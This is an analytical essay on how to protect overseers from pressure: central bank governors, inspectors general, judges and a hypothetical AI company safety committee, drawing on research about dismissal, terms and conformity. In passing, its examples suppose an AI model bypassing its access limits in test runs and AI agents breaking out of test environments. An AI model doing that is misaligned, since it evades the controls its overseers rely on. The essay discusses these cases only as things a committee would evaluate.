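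The comparison leaves some doubt because a government may replace the governor when it sees trouble coming, and the researchers could allow only for trouble that already showed in their data. Their category also mixes dismissals with other departures. In India in 2016, Raghuram Rajan left at the end of a three-year term, after public attacks and without the two-year extension that earlier governors had received. A for-cause clause would not have kept him in office. Bolhuis and colleagues cite an earlier study, Vuletin and Zhu (2011), which found that inflation rose when governments removed governors early or replaced them with allies, but not after routine changes at the end of a term.

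There is good evidence that replacing a central bank governor for political reasons changes policy, but much weaker evidence that a protective law prevents it. Bolhuis and colleagues found that long-term inflation expectations overshot the official target by about one percentage point in countries where most changes of governor were political, and by more than two points where nearly all were. They found no such pattern when they ranked countries by the central bank's legal independence.

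Governments that cannot easily dismiss a central bank governor can still choose the next one. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) examined 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. It rated how independent of the government each new governor seemed, using biographies, press reports and a survey of 262 economists. Legal reforms, including changes to the rules on dismissal, did not lead to the appointment of more independent governors. Where the bank had also gained the power to set monetary policy, reforms to protect governors were associated with more political appointments, probably because governments had more reason to give a friend the job when it carried more power and protection. This happened less in countries that were under outside scrutiny because they were joining the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund.

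Some national trait might explain both the laws and the appointments, so Ioannidou and colleagues used the spread of reforms within regions. A country is more likely to change its law when its neighbors do, whatever its own voters think of inflation. The result held, but neighbors also share crises and political fashions, so the method can't fully rule out other explanations. The researchers also tracked markets over the 11 days around each announcement, too short a time for a nation's attitude to inflation to change. Government bonds did slightly better when the new governor seemed more independent. This shows what investors expected, which may differ from what the governor went on to do.

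A protective law does not always stop a determined government. Ioannidou and colleagues give examples from countries whose central banks were independent by law. In Turkey, where President Erdogan was feuding with the bank over interest rates, one governor lasted 16 months and the next less than five. In Greece, prosecutors charged the governor's wife, which many people saw as an attempt to make the governor resign. A court acquitted her many years later.

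The law may still have a slow effect. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, found that gains in central bank independence affect inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. Researchers who look only a year or two past a reform could miss most of the benefit. But over a longer period other things change too, which makes the reform's effect harder to isolate.

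### The dismissal of the inspectors general

US inspectors general look for fraud, waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The president may dismiss them over a disagreement, but has to tell Congress first. During his first term, President Trump dismissed some of them and cited only a "loss of confidence." Congress responded in 2022 with an amendment that requires "detailed and case-specific reasons" as well as 30 days' notice, according to the news site Law & Crime. The rule puts no real limit on the grounds for dismissal, and nobody is assigned to judge whether the reasons are good.

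Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general soon after returning to office, according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the White House personnel office sent two-sentence emails on January 24, 2025, that cited "changing priorities." The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress had received no notice. Eight of the inspectors sued in February.

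In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that President Trump had broken the law by firing inspectors general without giving Congress 30 days' notice, but she refused to reinstate them. To be reinstated by court order, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later remedy such as back pay could not repair. If Trump had given the notice, they would have served only 30 more days. If Reyes had reinstated them, he could have given the notice then and removed them a month later. Losing those 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm," Reyes wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

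Reyes left open whether the inspectors could get back pay and paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In June 2026 the Court ended for-cause protection at the Federal Trade Commission in that case and, on the same day, preserved it at the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*. By late July 2026 the two sides were preparing to ask for a final judgment, and none of the eight inspectors had been reinstated or received any other relief. Trump had nominated successors to four of them within four months of the dismissals.

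Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, had fuller legal protection against dismissal and fared better in court. She had worked in the US attorney's office in Manhattan for nearly ten years when the Justice Department dismissed her by email in July 2025. The department cited the president's constitutional powers and no fault of hers. She says the real reason was her father, the former FBI director James Comey, or her supposed political views. The law allows the department to dismiss such prosecutors only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service," and only after notice and a chance to answer. In October 2026 the trial judge ruled in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that the dismissal was illegal (Furman, 2026).

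Furman granted Comey reinstatement and back pay, but only up to December 20, 2025, the date he inferred she had taken another job. The ruling came 15 months after her dismissal and protected her pay and employment record, but it did not return her to her cases.

The two rulings differ mainly because, if the government had obeyed the law, Comey would have kept her job, while the inspectors general would have kept theirs for only another month. A rule that requires only notice and reasons protects people only through the delay and any embarrassment the reasons cause. Neither rule kept anyone at work while the courts considered their cases, which the fourth item of the draft clause is meant to do.

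### When the employer can abolish the post

In 2024, Caputo proposed giving safety staff in AI companies the kind of protection from removal that heads of independent agencies then had. OpenAI's published framework at the time gave members of its Safety Advisory Group no such protection. The proposal would add it, have the board ratify appointments, and give the group dedicated funding that does not depend on the company's growth.

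A for-cause clause is in one respect easier to enforce against a company than against a government. The Justice Department argued that the Constitution gives the president the power to dismiss prosecutors and that Congress may not limit it. A company cannot make that argument against a contract it signed.

In other respects a company is harder. Congress can abolish or reorganize an agency, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but it has to pass a law to do so, in public and usually with the president's signature. A company's directors can abolish a safety committee in an afternoon. The draft therefore needs a fifth item, to stop a company from doing what Google did to its AI council:

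5. Abolishing the chair's post or the committee, moving its powers elsewhere, or cutting its pay, staff, budget or access to information counts as removing the chair, unless the arbitrator finds that the change had nothing to do with a safety decision.

Companies also reorganize for ordinary reasons, and the arbitrator would have to tell those from pretexts. The safety committee would have little reason to complain if the invented company merged a dozen committees under a plan announced the year before. But the arbitrator would have good reason to suspect a pretext if the reorganization began three weeks into the delay, affected only the safety committee and left nobody with the power to stop a release.

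Investors may also react differently to independent AI safety overseers than to independent central bank governors. Ioannidou and colleagues found that investors welcomed independent governors. This is probably because bondholders lose money from inflation. An AI company's shareholders, however, lose money when safety overseers cause delays. A government that replaces a stubborn governor with a friend may face higher borrowing costs within days, while an AI company that dismissed its safety chair might see its share price rise.

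Friendly appointments are likely to be at least as much of a problem in a company. A chief executive who cannot dismiss the chair has more reason to choose an agreeable one, so protection from dismissal will do little unless someone else appoints the chair.

A for-cause clause may suit a company's safety decisions better in one way, because many of them need to hold for only a few weeks. Thirty days made little difference to inspectors general who might otherwise have served for years. Under the draft clause, the chair of the invented committee would stay for at least 60 days after the company gave notice, four days longer than the eight-week delay. Even if the arbitrator then wrongly sided with the company, the engineers would have had time to fix the model, unless the board had used its override in the meantime.

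## How long should terms be, and should they be renewable?

The draft clause protects the chair of the hypothetical safety committee only until the term ends. The company can then decline to renew it. Raghuram Rajan left India's central bank when his term was not renewed.

Suppose the chair earns $200,000 a year and wants a second four-year term, worth $800,000. An unpopular delay in the first year might cut the chance of renewal by 5 percentage points, because many of the people who lost money will have forgotten it or changed jobs by the time the company decides. The same delay two months before the decision might cut the chance by 40 points. The chair's expected loss rises from $40,000 to $320,000, even though the model is no safer. The chair may not notice the effect, and may just find the case for a delay weaker than they would have three years earlier.

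### Judges facing a vote

The best evidence of this effect comes from American state courts, where judges make thousands of similar decisions and their terms end on known dates.

Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 sentences that Pennsylvania judges imposed in the 1990s for aggravated assault, rape and robbery. These judges face a yes-or-no vote with no opponent every ten years, and American trial judges seldom lose their seats. Huber and Gordon still expected all the Pennsylvania judges to become harsher as the vote approached. Voters know little about judges and hear mainly about sentences that were too short, since the news covers robberies by people who got short sentences but not sentences that were two years longer than necessary.

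Huber and Gordon adjusted for the guideline sentence, the type of crime and the defendant's age, sex and race. In one version, they also compared each judge only with the same judge at other times. Judges about to face a vote gave longer sentences than judges who had just won one, by 24 to 37 percent of the median sentence of about a year. The increase is roughly 12 to 17 percent of the average sentence, which is 25 months because a few long sentences pull it up. They attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 extra years of prison to the approaching votes.

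The visible downside of an AI overseer's decisions is usually delayed releases, so the same reasoning predicts that overseers who want another term will become more lenient near the end of their current one. After a widely reported accident, they might become stricter instead, because the people deciding on renewal would be looking for careless releases.

Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found a similar pattern in Washington State, where judges stand for election every four years and can face challengers. They had records on 265 judges and focused on 18,447 sentences for murder, rape, robbery and assault between 1995 and 2006. Sentences were 6.8 months longer at the end of a judge's term than at the beginning, a difference of about 10 percent of the average sentence. Only 39 of 456 bids for re-election met an opponent in the primary, so even a small risk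 of losing the job seems to have been enough to affect sentencing.

Judges seem to give harsher sentences before elections because they face re-election, rather than because worse cases come to court or prosecutors bargain harder then. Berdejó and Yuchtman found no increase among judges who were about to retire, though the same judges had shown one in earlier terms. Among judges whom nobody challenged, the increase ended in late July, when the deadline for opponents to enter the race passed. If the elections for governor or attorney general had caused it, it would have lasted until November. The retiring judges are the closest match for an overseer on a single term, and the approaching end of their terms made no clear difference to their sentences.

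Most of the increase came from sentences above the range recommended by the state's guidelines. When Berdejó and Yuchtman capped those sentences at the top of the range, the effect almost disappeared. Pressure seems to matter most where an official has discretion, which fits the central bank evidence that limits on lending did more than rules about the governor.

Neither study shows which sentences were right, and the judges may have been too lenient early in their terms. But how soon a judge faces an election is not a good reason to give two people different sentences for the same crime.

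Dippel and Poyker (2021), in *Rules Versus Norms*, looked for this effect in sentences from ten states. They confirmed it in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, but found no statistically significant effect in the other seven. The best predictor of the effect was whether sitting judges tend to face challengers, which suggests that renewal creates pressure only when it might really be refused. But ten states are too few to settle the matter, and judges in Kentucky and Tennessee showed no clear effect even though they faced challengers at least as often as those in Washington.

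### A court that stopped renewing terms

The European Court of Human Rights has one judge for each member state, and that judge normally sits in cases against the state that nominated them. Until 2010 judges served six-year terms and could seek another, so a judge who wanted to stay had a reason to side with their home government. A reform then replaced these with non-renewable nine-year terms, and it applied immediately to judges already in office.

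In *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, Stiansen compared the same judges before and after they lost the possibility of reappointment. They became significantly less likely to side with their own state. Because the judges were the same, better appointments cannot explain the result. Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues (2022) report in *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication* that the final version of the study, published in 2022, has the same conclusion.

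A judge may vote against a government while excusing most of what it did, so Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, read the separate opinions that judges attached to the court's rulings. After the reform, more of these opinions criticized the judge's own state and fewer defended it. Judges also more often treated violations as systemic problems and advised their governments on how to fix them.

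This is stronger evidence for single terms than any comparison between different courts. But the reform both lengthened terms and ended renewal, so it's unclear how much each change contributed. A single two-year term might not work as well as a single nine-year one.

Larsson and colleagues found that 16 of 24 international courts still expressly allow reappointment. They suggest that the pressure on judges may be greatest where outsiders can see how each one voted. Keeping individual votes secret would give a company's safety committee only limited protection. The European Union's Court of Justice does not publish its judges' votes, yet *Shaping the Bench* found that governments still considered judges' ideology and influence when deciding whom to reappoint. An AI company's managers work much closer to its committee than governments do to the court, and could probably guess who had argued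 for a delay.

### The job after this one

Overseers limited to a single term can't hope for reappointment, but they may still hope for promotion. US federal appeals judges serve for life, so they don't need reappointment, but some could be promoted to the Supreme Court. *Courting the President* (Black and Owens, 2016) examined how the judges most likely to be promoted behaved when the Supreme Court had a vacancy and when it did not. During vacancies, they voted more often in line with the president's preferences and ruled more often for the federal government. They also wrote more dissents, perhaps to get noticed. Judges with little prospect of promotion did not change in the same way.

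Overseers on a single term may be more exposed than these judges, because they will need another job afterward unless they retire. A member of the invented committee might hope to run a research group at the company, or to join a competitor that would rather not hire someone known for delaying releases. Stiansen raises the same possibility about Strasbourg, where governments can reward loyal judges with other prestigious posts.

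The company could agree not to employ committee members for two years after they leave, and to keep paying them during that time. For the chair this would cost $400,000, a thousandth of the sales lost to the eight-week delay. The agreement would not cover job offers from competitors, investors or governments. A ban on working anywhere in the industry would cover more of these offers, but it would drive away many of the people who understand the technology best. Closing off promotion may also affect the quality of members' work. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* notes the argument that a norm against promoting judges makes them more independent but gives them less reason to excel.

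### Terms that the president can cut short

Erika McEntarfer began a four-year term as US commissioner of labor statistics in January 2024. On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump ordered McEntarfer's dismissal within hours, alleging without evidence that someone had rigged the figures. The law sets the term at four years "unless sooner removed" and specifies no grounds for removal.

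McEntarfer had served about a year and a half. Her term let her, a Biden appointee, stay on after Trump took office, and it made her dismissal stand out as an early one. But it gave her no protection once Trump was angry enough to ignore the embarrassment. Her position closely resembles that of an AI evaluator, who also reports measurements that powerful people may dislike. Career staff compile the job figures and routinely revise them as late survey answers arrive, so replacing the commissioner would not by itself have changed the numbers. But those staff know she was fired, and may feel pressure when they produce the next report.

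The director of the US naval reactors program has had a more secure post. The program is responsible for the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers, and the director, usually an admiral, answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. President Reagan set the term at eight years in 1982, and Congress later wrote the arrangement into law. The three directors between 1988 and 2012 each served about eight years, under presidents of both parties.

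The rules allow the government to end that term early too, so for-cause protection does not explain the difference. It may be partly because two departments share the post and few people are qualified for it. The director also seldom publishes anything that embarrasses a president, whereas the labor statistics commissioner publishes bad news whenever the economy weakens. This record does not show whether the eight-year term would protect a director who kept the submarine fleet in port before an election.

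Even in this post, not every director has served the full term. Admiral John Richardson left in 2015, after less than three years, to become the Navy's top officer. Nothing suggests that he softened a safety decision to win the promotion, but a long term can't ensure continuity if the holder is free to leave for a better job.

### One-year terms at Anthropic

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) need one another's votes every year to stay, so they are always within a year of a vote. A Pennsylvania judge serves a ten-year term and is that close to a vote only in the last year.

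The most direct pressure comes from the other trustees. If there were five trustees, any three could together replace the other two within a year. A trustee who wanted to remove a director over a safety dispute, while the rest preferred to wait, would have to consider whether pressing the point would lose them their seat the next year. Over time, the group might come to consist of people who rarely disagree.

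Managers and investors would have to act through the trustees, perhaps by complaining that one of them is unreasonable or by sharing information more freely with the others. The trustees depend on the company for much of what they know about it, so several of them may come to see a demanding colleague as an obstacle to good relations with the company.

A one-year term that the other trustees renew is still much less dangerous than one that management controls, like those on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Trustees will usually know why a colleague took an unpopular position, which voters in Pennsylvania seldom do, and they have no shares that would lose value from a delay. A trustee with a full-time job elsewhere can also afford to lose the seat. Annual renewal also lets the trustees quickly replace someone who has stopped doing the work. Single terms of three or four years would keep some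 of that flexibility and stop a majority from dropping a dissenter after a few months.

### Replacing a majority

Suppose a safety committee has five members with single five-year terms, staggered so that one ends each year. A new board of directors wants faster releases and will appoint only people who agree. The board needs three of the five seats for a majority.

The new directors need three years to appoint a majority if they arrive just after a term has ended, because they must wait a year for their first appointment, but only two years if they arrive just before a term ends and can fill one seat at once. In general, if a body has *n* seats and evenly spaced terms of *T* years, and *m* seats make a majority, appointing a majority takes between (*m* − 1) × *T*/*n* and *m* × *T*/*n* years. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, so a president who relied only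 on expiring terms would need six to eight years to appoint four of them.

Members who leave early shorten the wait. The table assumes they leave soon after the new directors arrive, with years left in their terms.

| Members who leave early | Wait for a majority if the directors arrive just after a term ends | Wait if they arrive just before a term ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 2 years |
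| One | 2 years | 1 year |
| Two | 1 year | None |
| Three | None | None |

Early departures are common. Anthropic named its first five trustees in September 2023, and two had left by the following April, one to avoid conflicts of interest and the other, Paul Christiano, for a government job. Suppose each member of the invented committee has only a 10 percent chance of leaving early in any year. Directors who arrive just after a term has ended will fill two seats by the end of the second year, and will have a majority if one of the other three members leaves by then. The chance that all three stay for both years is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 percent, so the directors have a 47 percent chance of a majority within two years instead of three.

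Directors could also encourage committee members to leave by making the work unpleasant or offering them better jobs. The committee would be safer if someone other than the directors, such as the remaining members, filled seats that fall vacant early. Replacements should serve only the rest of the original term. Otherwise, if three members resigned in one month, their successors' new five-year terms would all end together.

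An appointer can also leave seats empty. Larsson and colleagues describe how the United States, starting in 2016, blocked appointments and reappointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. Appointments required the agreement of all member states, so one government could paralyze the body by withholding agreement until members' terms ran out. Zimbabwe did much the same to the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community.

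Empty seats could leave the safety committee unable to meet. If the company needs the committee's approval to release a model, the directors have a strong reason to fill the seats. But if the company may release any model the committee has not objected to, the directors can prevent objections by appointing nobody.

Some courts, including the European Union's Court of Justice, keep judges in office until a successor arrives. This prevents vacancies from halting the court's work, but it also lets the appointer keep an agreeable member for years after the term ends and replace a troublesome one the next day. Members whose terms have ended are in effect serving at will. A company could avoid this by limiting the extra time to, say, three months, after which the remaining members would fill the seat.

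### What long single terms cost

Long terms can leave overseers with outdated knowledge. Someone who joined a safety committee for a five-year term in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, would still be serving at the end of 2026. An expert in how chatbots produce offensive text might now have to judge whether hundreds of AI agents can break out of a test environment. Members can learn, and staff can brief them, but busy part-time members may still fall behind.

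Single terms force out people who have become good at the job. Larsson and colleagues warn that when judges cannot stay, a court's permanent staff may gain influence at their expense, and fewer good candidates may give up other careers for a post they must leave. They know of no studies that test either concern. The shift of influence to staff could be more serious in an AI company than in a court, because the staff may report to the managers whom the oversight committee is supposed to check.

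Shorter terms bring in new knowledge faster, but they also let a hostile appointer replace members faster. If three-year terms were evenly spaced, the new directors would appoint a majority of the five-member committee in less than two years. Members would also spend more of each term thinking about their next job. A company could instead keep five-year terms and require that at least two members have recently done technical work on advanced models, so that each new appointment fills a gap in the committee's knowledge.

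A poor appointee is harder to deal with. Suppose a member attends every meeting and reads every report but consistently misjudges risks, and the others realize this after a year. If the term is five years and members can be removed only for cause, the member would stay for four more years. With a renewable two-year term, the appointer could replace the member after one more year. Hope of renewal may also make members work harder, though Larsson and colleagues point out that this works only if the appointer can tell who is working well.

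One reason to give long single terms to committees more readily than to individuals is that a person with bad judgment who holds a post alone could make bad decisions for five years, while the other members of a five-person committee could outvote them. Most international courts let the other judges decide whether to remove a member, and the European Court of Human Rights requires a two-thirds majority. This keeps the decision away from governments, but judges may be reluctant to act against a colleague, and removal usually requires misconduct or an inability to do the work.

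## What helps a person hold to an unpopular decision?

Legal protection can't explain why Arthur Burns and Jerome Powell responded so differently to presidents who wanted lower interest rates. Both chaired the Federal Reserve, whose governors a president can remove only for cause, so they had much the same protection. Burns loosened monetary policy before the 1972 election, as President Nixon had asked. Powell resisted President Trump's demands in 2025, and by January 2026 he was under criminal investigation.

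### Burns and Nixon

Burns and Nixon had known each other for about a decade when Burns took over the Fed in February 1970. Before the 1960 election, which Nixon lost, Burns had warned him that the economy was about to weaken and had recommended easier credit. Burns later worked in Nixon's White House as an economic adviser. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) recounts that Nixon joked at the swearing-in that he respected Burns's independence but hoped Burns would conclude that "my views are the ones that should be followed."

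Nixon secretly taped his conversations and Burns kept a diary, so historians have records of what followed from both men. In July 1971 Burns wrote that Nixon's manner was "imperial" and that he was supposed to "toe the mark." That autumn Nixon sent Burns a stern letter demanding faster growth in the money supply. As Abrams (2006) describes in *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns*, the White House also leaked a proposal to enlarge the Fed's board, which would have let Nixon appoint a majority. It planted a false story that Burns wanted a large pay raise, when he had suggested a pay cut. Nixon also let Burns know that the president would choose the other governors, and in December he told his budget director, George Shultz, "I'm not going to let him name his people."

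Nixon put pressure on Burns through Burns's reputation, his influence over his own board and his loyalty to a friend, without changing the law that protected his seat. Burns's four-year term as chair also ended in early 1974, so if Nixon won the election, he would decide whether Burns kept the job.

In October 1971 Fed chairman Arthur Burns told Nixon that banks already had plenty of money to lend and that the economy would recover. Two months later he phoned to report that the Fed had cut the discount rate, which it charges banks for loans, to 4.5 percent. He said this was partly to put the Fed's rate-setting committee "on notice" that he wanted more aggressive steps. "Just kick 'em in the rump a little," Nixon replied. Giving way did little to ease the pressure on Burns. By February 1972 the money supply was growing at an annual rate of 10 percent, yet Nixon told aides that "war is going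 to be declared if he doesn't come around some." Inflation, which price controls had held to 3.6 percent in 1972, reached 9.6 percent in 1973 and 11.8 percent in 1974.

If Burns had refused, some members of the rate-setting committee would have supported him. Between February 1970 and the election, members cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy.

Burns may not have thought he was giving in to pressure. He had argued for wage and price controls since May 1970, when Nixon still opposed them, so he was capable of defying the president. Once the controls were in force, he may have believed that they would hold down prices while looser monetary policy reduced unemployment. Abrams thinks the question may never be settled, but doubts that Burns would have been so eager to loosen policy without the political connection. Burns could have been both sincere and influenced by pressure,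 since a person under pressure may find a convenient argument more persuasive than it should be.

### What the pressure did to prices

Drechsel searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 and Clinton had 6. Some of these contacts may not have involved pressure, because a president may simply want the chair's advice in a recession. Recessions also lead the Fed to cut rates, so a simple comparison could attribute cuts to the meetings that the Fed would have made anyway.

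Drechsel therefore built a statistical model of how the number of meetings, interest rates, prices, output, government spending and the deficit move together. The model predicts each quarter's figures from those of the previous two years and attributes its errors to several kinds of shock. Drechsel counts a shock as political pressure only if it raises the number of meetings, lowers interest rates and, at first, raises prices. It must also explain more of the jump in meetings in late 1971 than all other shocks combined, because the tapes and the diary show what Nixon wanted from Burns in those months.

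A shock that added ten meetings in one quarter lowered interest rates by about one percentage point and left prices about 4 percent higher several years later, with no clear gain in output or employment. Nixon met or called Burns 34 times in the second half of 1971. Drechsel concludes that half of Nixon's pressure, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7 percent over the following decade.

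The 7 percent figure is rough. The model assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so only the later increase is a finding. The calculation also counts all 17 meetings as pressure. The margin of error is wide. Even the narrower of Drechsel's two ranges, which has a 68 percent chance of containing the true effect, excludes zero only at some points in the decade. In *Discussion*, Handlan (2024) raised a concern about the many other shocks of the 1970s. Drechsel got similar results after adding evidence of President Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s, so the finding is less likely to be peculiar to Nixon's years.

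The study is much less useful for understanding what makes a Fed chair resist. By definition, it counts only pressure that came with lower interest rates, so it would hardly register a president who pushed hard without getting them. It would also miss most pressure applied in public. Trump, for example, had only nine meetings or calls with the Fed chair in his first term, according to the chair's calendar.

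### Powell and Trump

*Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which tracks public pressure on the Fed day by day since the late Reagan years, describes Trump's campaign against Powell as confrontational, with explicit threats to remove him early. On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas about Powell's Senate committee testimony on the cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters.

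Powell released a statement and a video that Sunday evening rather than leaving the matter to lawyers. In *Statement by Federal Reserve Chair Jerome H. Powell* (2026), he accepted that no one is above the law but placed the subpoenas in the context of the administration's "threats and ongoing pressure." He said the threat of charges was a consequence of the Fed setting interest rates based on its own assessment of the public good, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Served With DOJ Subpoenas; Powell Vows to Stand Firm* (2026).

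The department closed the investigation in April, though the prosecutor said she would "not hesitate" to restart it, according to Fortune (2026). A few days later, the Fed left rates unchanged at Powell's last meeting as chair. Unusually, he then stayed on as an ordinary governor, a seat he can keep until January 2028, which denied Trump a vacancy to fill. In September the Fed's inspector general reported no evidence that Powell had committed a crime, but criticized the management of a project whose cost had more than doubled. The attorney general then said the department would not reopen the case (Brown, 2026, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*).

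Powell's record doesn't prove that the pressure had no effect. The Fed cut rates three times in the last four months of 2025. It cited a weaker job market, and the cuts were much smaller than Trump wanted, but outsiders can't be sure that it would have made the same cuts if he had kept quiet.

Still, Powell plainly refused much of what Trump wanted, and his circumstances made that easier than it was for Burns. He had no friendship with Trump to protect. He was 73, had been chair for eight years and could not expect Trump to give him another term. His colleagues also acted together when the board voted unanimously in December 2025 to reappoint the presidents of the regional Fed banks, who take part in rate decisions (Ma, 2025, *The Fed just ‘Trump-proofed’ itself with a unanimous move*). And Trump made his demands in public, so everybody would have noticed if Powell had met them, whereas Nixon's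 calls stayed secret for years. With only two men to compare, we cannot tell which of these differences mattered most, or whether Powell was simply more stubborn.

Staying in office under pressure can also look political. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, called Powell's continued presence "unprecedented" and said it undermined the Fed's independence, according to Fox Business' *Trump economic advisor says 'it's time' for Powell to leave Fed* (2026). Hassett works for the president who wants to fill the seat, but his complaint has some merit. Irwin (2026) suggests in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* that Powell and two colleagues may feel freer to leave now that a Democratic Senate is likely to block unsuitable successors. Officials who time their departures for that reason are partly choosing their own successors.

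### The value of one ally

Unlike comparisons of Fed chairs, experiments can change one circumstance at a time. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked groups of college students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group worked for Asch, and these students gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous group went along with it in 36.8 percent of those 12 rounds, on average. About a quarter of them never did.

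When one other person in the group gave the right answer, students yielded only about a quarter as often, or roughly once in 12 rounds. Errors also fell sharply when the other dissenter chose a line even further off than the majority's. Having someone else disagree with the majority seems to have helped students resist it, whether or not that person was right.

Students who lost an ally made fewer errors afterward if the ally left the room, saying he had an appointment with the dean, than if he stayed and joined the majority, according to Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016).

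Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment in Switzerland with 210 people and got an error rate of 33 percent, close to his. Paying people for correct answers lowered the rate to 25 percent, a much smaller improvement than Asch got from a single ally, though the two experiments were 68 years apart. People also went along with the group on 38 percent of political statements, which have no measurable right answer. Of the traits they tested, including intelligence and self-esteem, only openness to experience was convincingly linked to conformity. A company would therefore find it hard to pick firm committee members with a personality test.

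These results may not carry over well to a safety committee. A student who agreed that a short line was long was plainly wrong, but a committee member may be right to defer to 300 engineers who know the model better. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* points out that results were mixed when Lalancette and Standing repeated Asch's experiment with a more ambiguous task. Asch's groups also gave no reasons for their answers and could do nothing to the student afterward.

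An internal overseer could face stronger pressure than participants in laboratory experiments do. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a study by Ušto and colleagues of 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, who conformed more when the majority came from their own group. The engineers who object to a delay are the overseer's own colleagues, and the overseer will have to keep working with them after the decision.

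Burns's case suggests that having allies is not enough. He had several on the rate-setting committee, yet he pressed them to loosen policy.

### When having to explain helps

Having to justify its decisions can make a committee decide more carefully under some conditions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, found that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached the decision than about the result. Under other conditions, having to explain can make no difference or make biases worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

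For *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked people about controversial political issues and told some of them that they would have to justify their answers. People who knew the audience's views and had not yet committed themselves shifted toward those views. People who did not know the audience's views considered more sides of the question. Those who had already stated a position put most of their effort into defending it.

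The members of the invented committee know what the head of product thinks of an eight-week delay. If they have to explain their decision to him first, the experiment suggests they will drift toward a shorter delay, perhaps without feeling that they have given in. They would do better to explain it to an outside reviewer whose opinion they can't guess. The company could keep a list of ten qualified reviewers and draw one by lot after the committee has written its decision.

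Professionals may not behave like the people in these experiments. *Do the Right Thing* put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting and found considerably different effects from those in the laboratory. Being accountable could lead them to emphasize whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### How often directors object

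Company directors seldom oppose managers openly. For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the government had a substantial stake. The directors disagreed with the chief executive on about 3 percent of the issues they discussed and asked for more information or a later update on 8 percent.

A 3 percent rate could mean that directors are timid, or that chief executives propose only what they expect the board to accept. Minutes also leave out anything people settled before the meeting. But managers offered the board a single option on 99 percent of the issues. A director who disliked that option would have had to object without an alternative, and asking for more information is easier. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee likewise asked for data more often than for delays.

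The best evidence on what happens to people who object comes from China, where listed companies must disclose independent directors' dissenting votes. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) compares directors on the same board voting on the same proposals between 2004 and 2012, so the results don't just reflect badly run companies provoking more dissent. Directors with the most to gain from a good reputation, such as younger ones, were more likely to dissent. Those who dissented went on to get more outside posts and were less likely to be punished by regulators.

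This contradicts the simple idea that people with careers ahead of them keep quiet. The reward probably depends on publicity, because regulators and other companies could see who had objected. Directors may also have been rewarded partly for good judgment, since they choose when to dissent and the sensible ones pick cases where they expect events to prove them right. Members of an AI company's safety committee usually object in private, and a successful delay doesn't show that they were right.

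### Setting up the committee

The invented company could use this evidence in five ways, and the support for them varies a lot.

Seating at least two independent members has the best evidence behind it. Having an ally made a large difference in Asch's conformity experiments, and an ally is easy to provide. I rate the evidence as strong in the laboratory and moderate outside it.

Three members would be safer than two, because one may leave or change sides, as Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI. The members also need to form their views separately, so each should write theirs down before the committee meets.

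There is moderate evidence from laboratory studies, but little from real companies, that it helps to write down the reasons for a decision before anyone reacts to it. In February, the committee would record what the tests found, why it wants to wait eight weeks and what would change its mind. Colleagues who complained in week three would then have to answer those reasons, and the members could check whether they had learned anything new or only heard how angry people were. However, people who have committed themselves in writing may spend their effort defending what they wrote. If the engineers fix the fault in five weeks, the committee should release the model then, and stating that condition at the start makes it easier to do so without losing face.

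Agreeing on thresholds in advance has moderate support, nearly all of it indirect. Abrams concludes from the Burns episode that the Fed should follow an explicit rule, because discretion leaves room for both bad judgment and manipulation. The evidence on lending limits and sentencing guidelines supports the same conclusion. For example, the committee and the head of product might agree in November that the release will wait if the model bypasses its access limits in more than 2 of every 1,000 test runs. Nobody knows yet whether the rule will delay the release. In February the model does it 9 times in 1,000 runs. If the true rate were 2 in 1,000, a result that bad would occur only about once in 4,000 such tests, so the head of product can't attribute it to bad luck. He can still ask to change the rule, but he has to ask openly, three months after accepting it.

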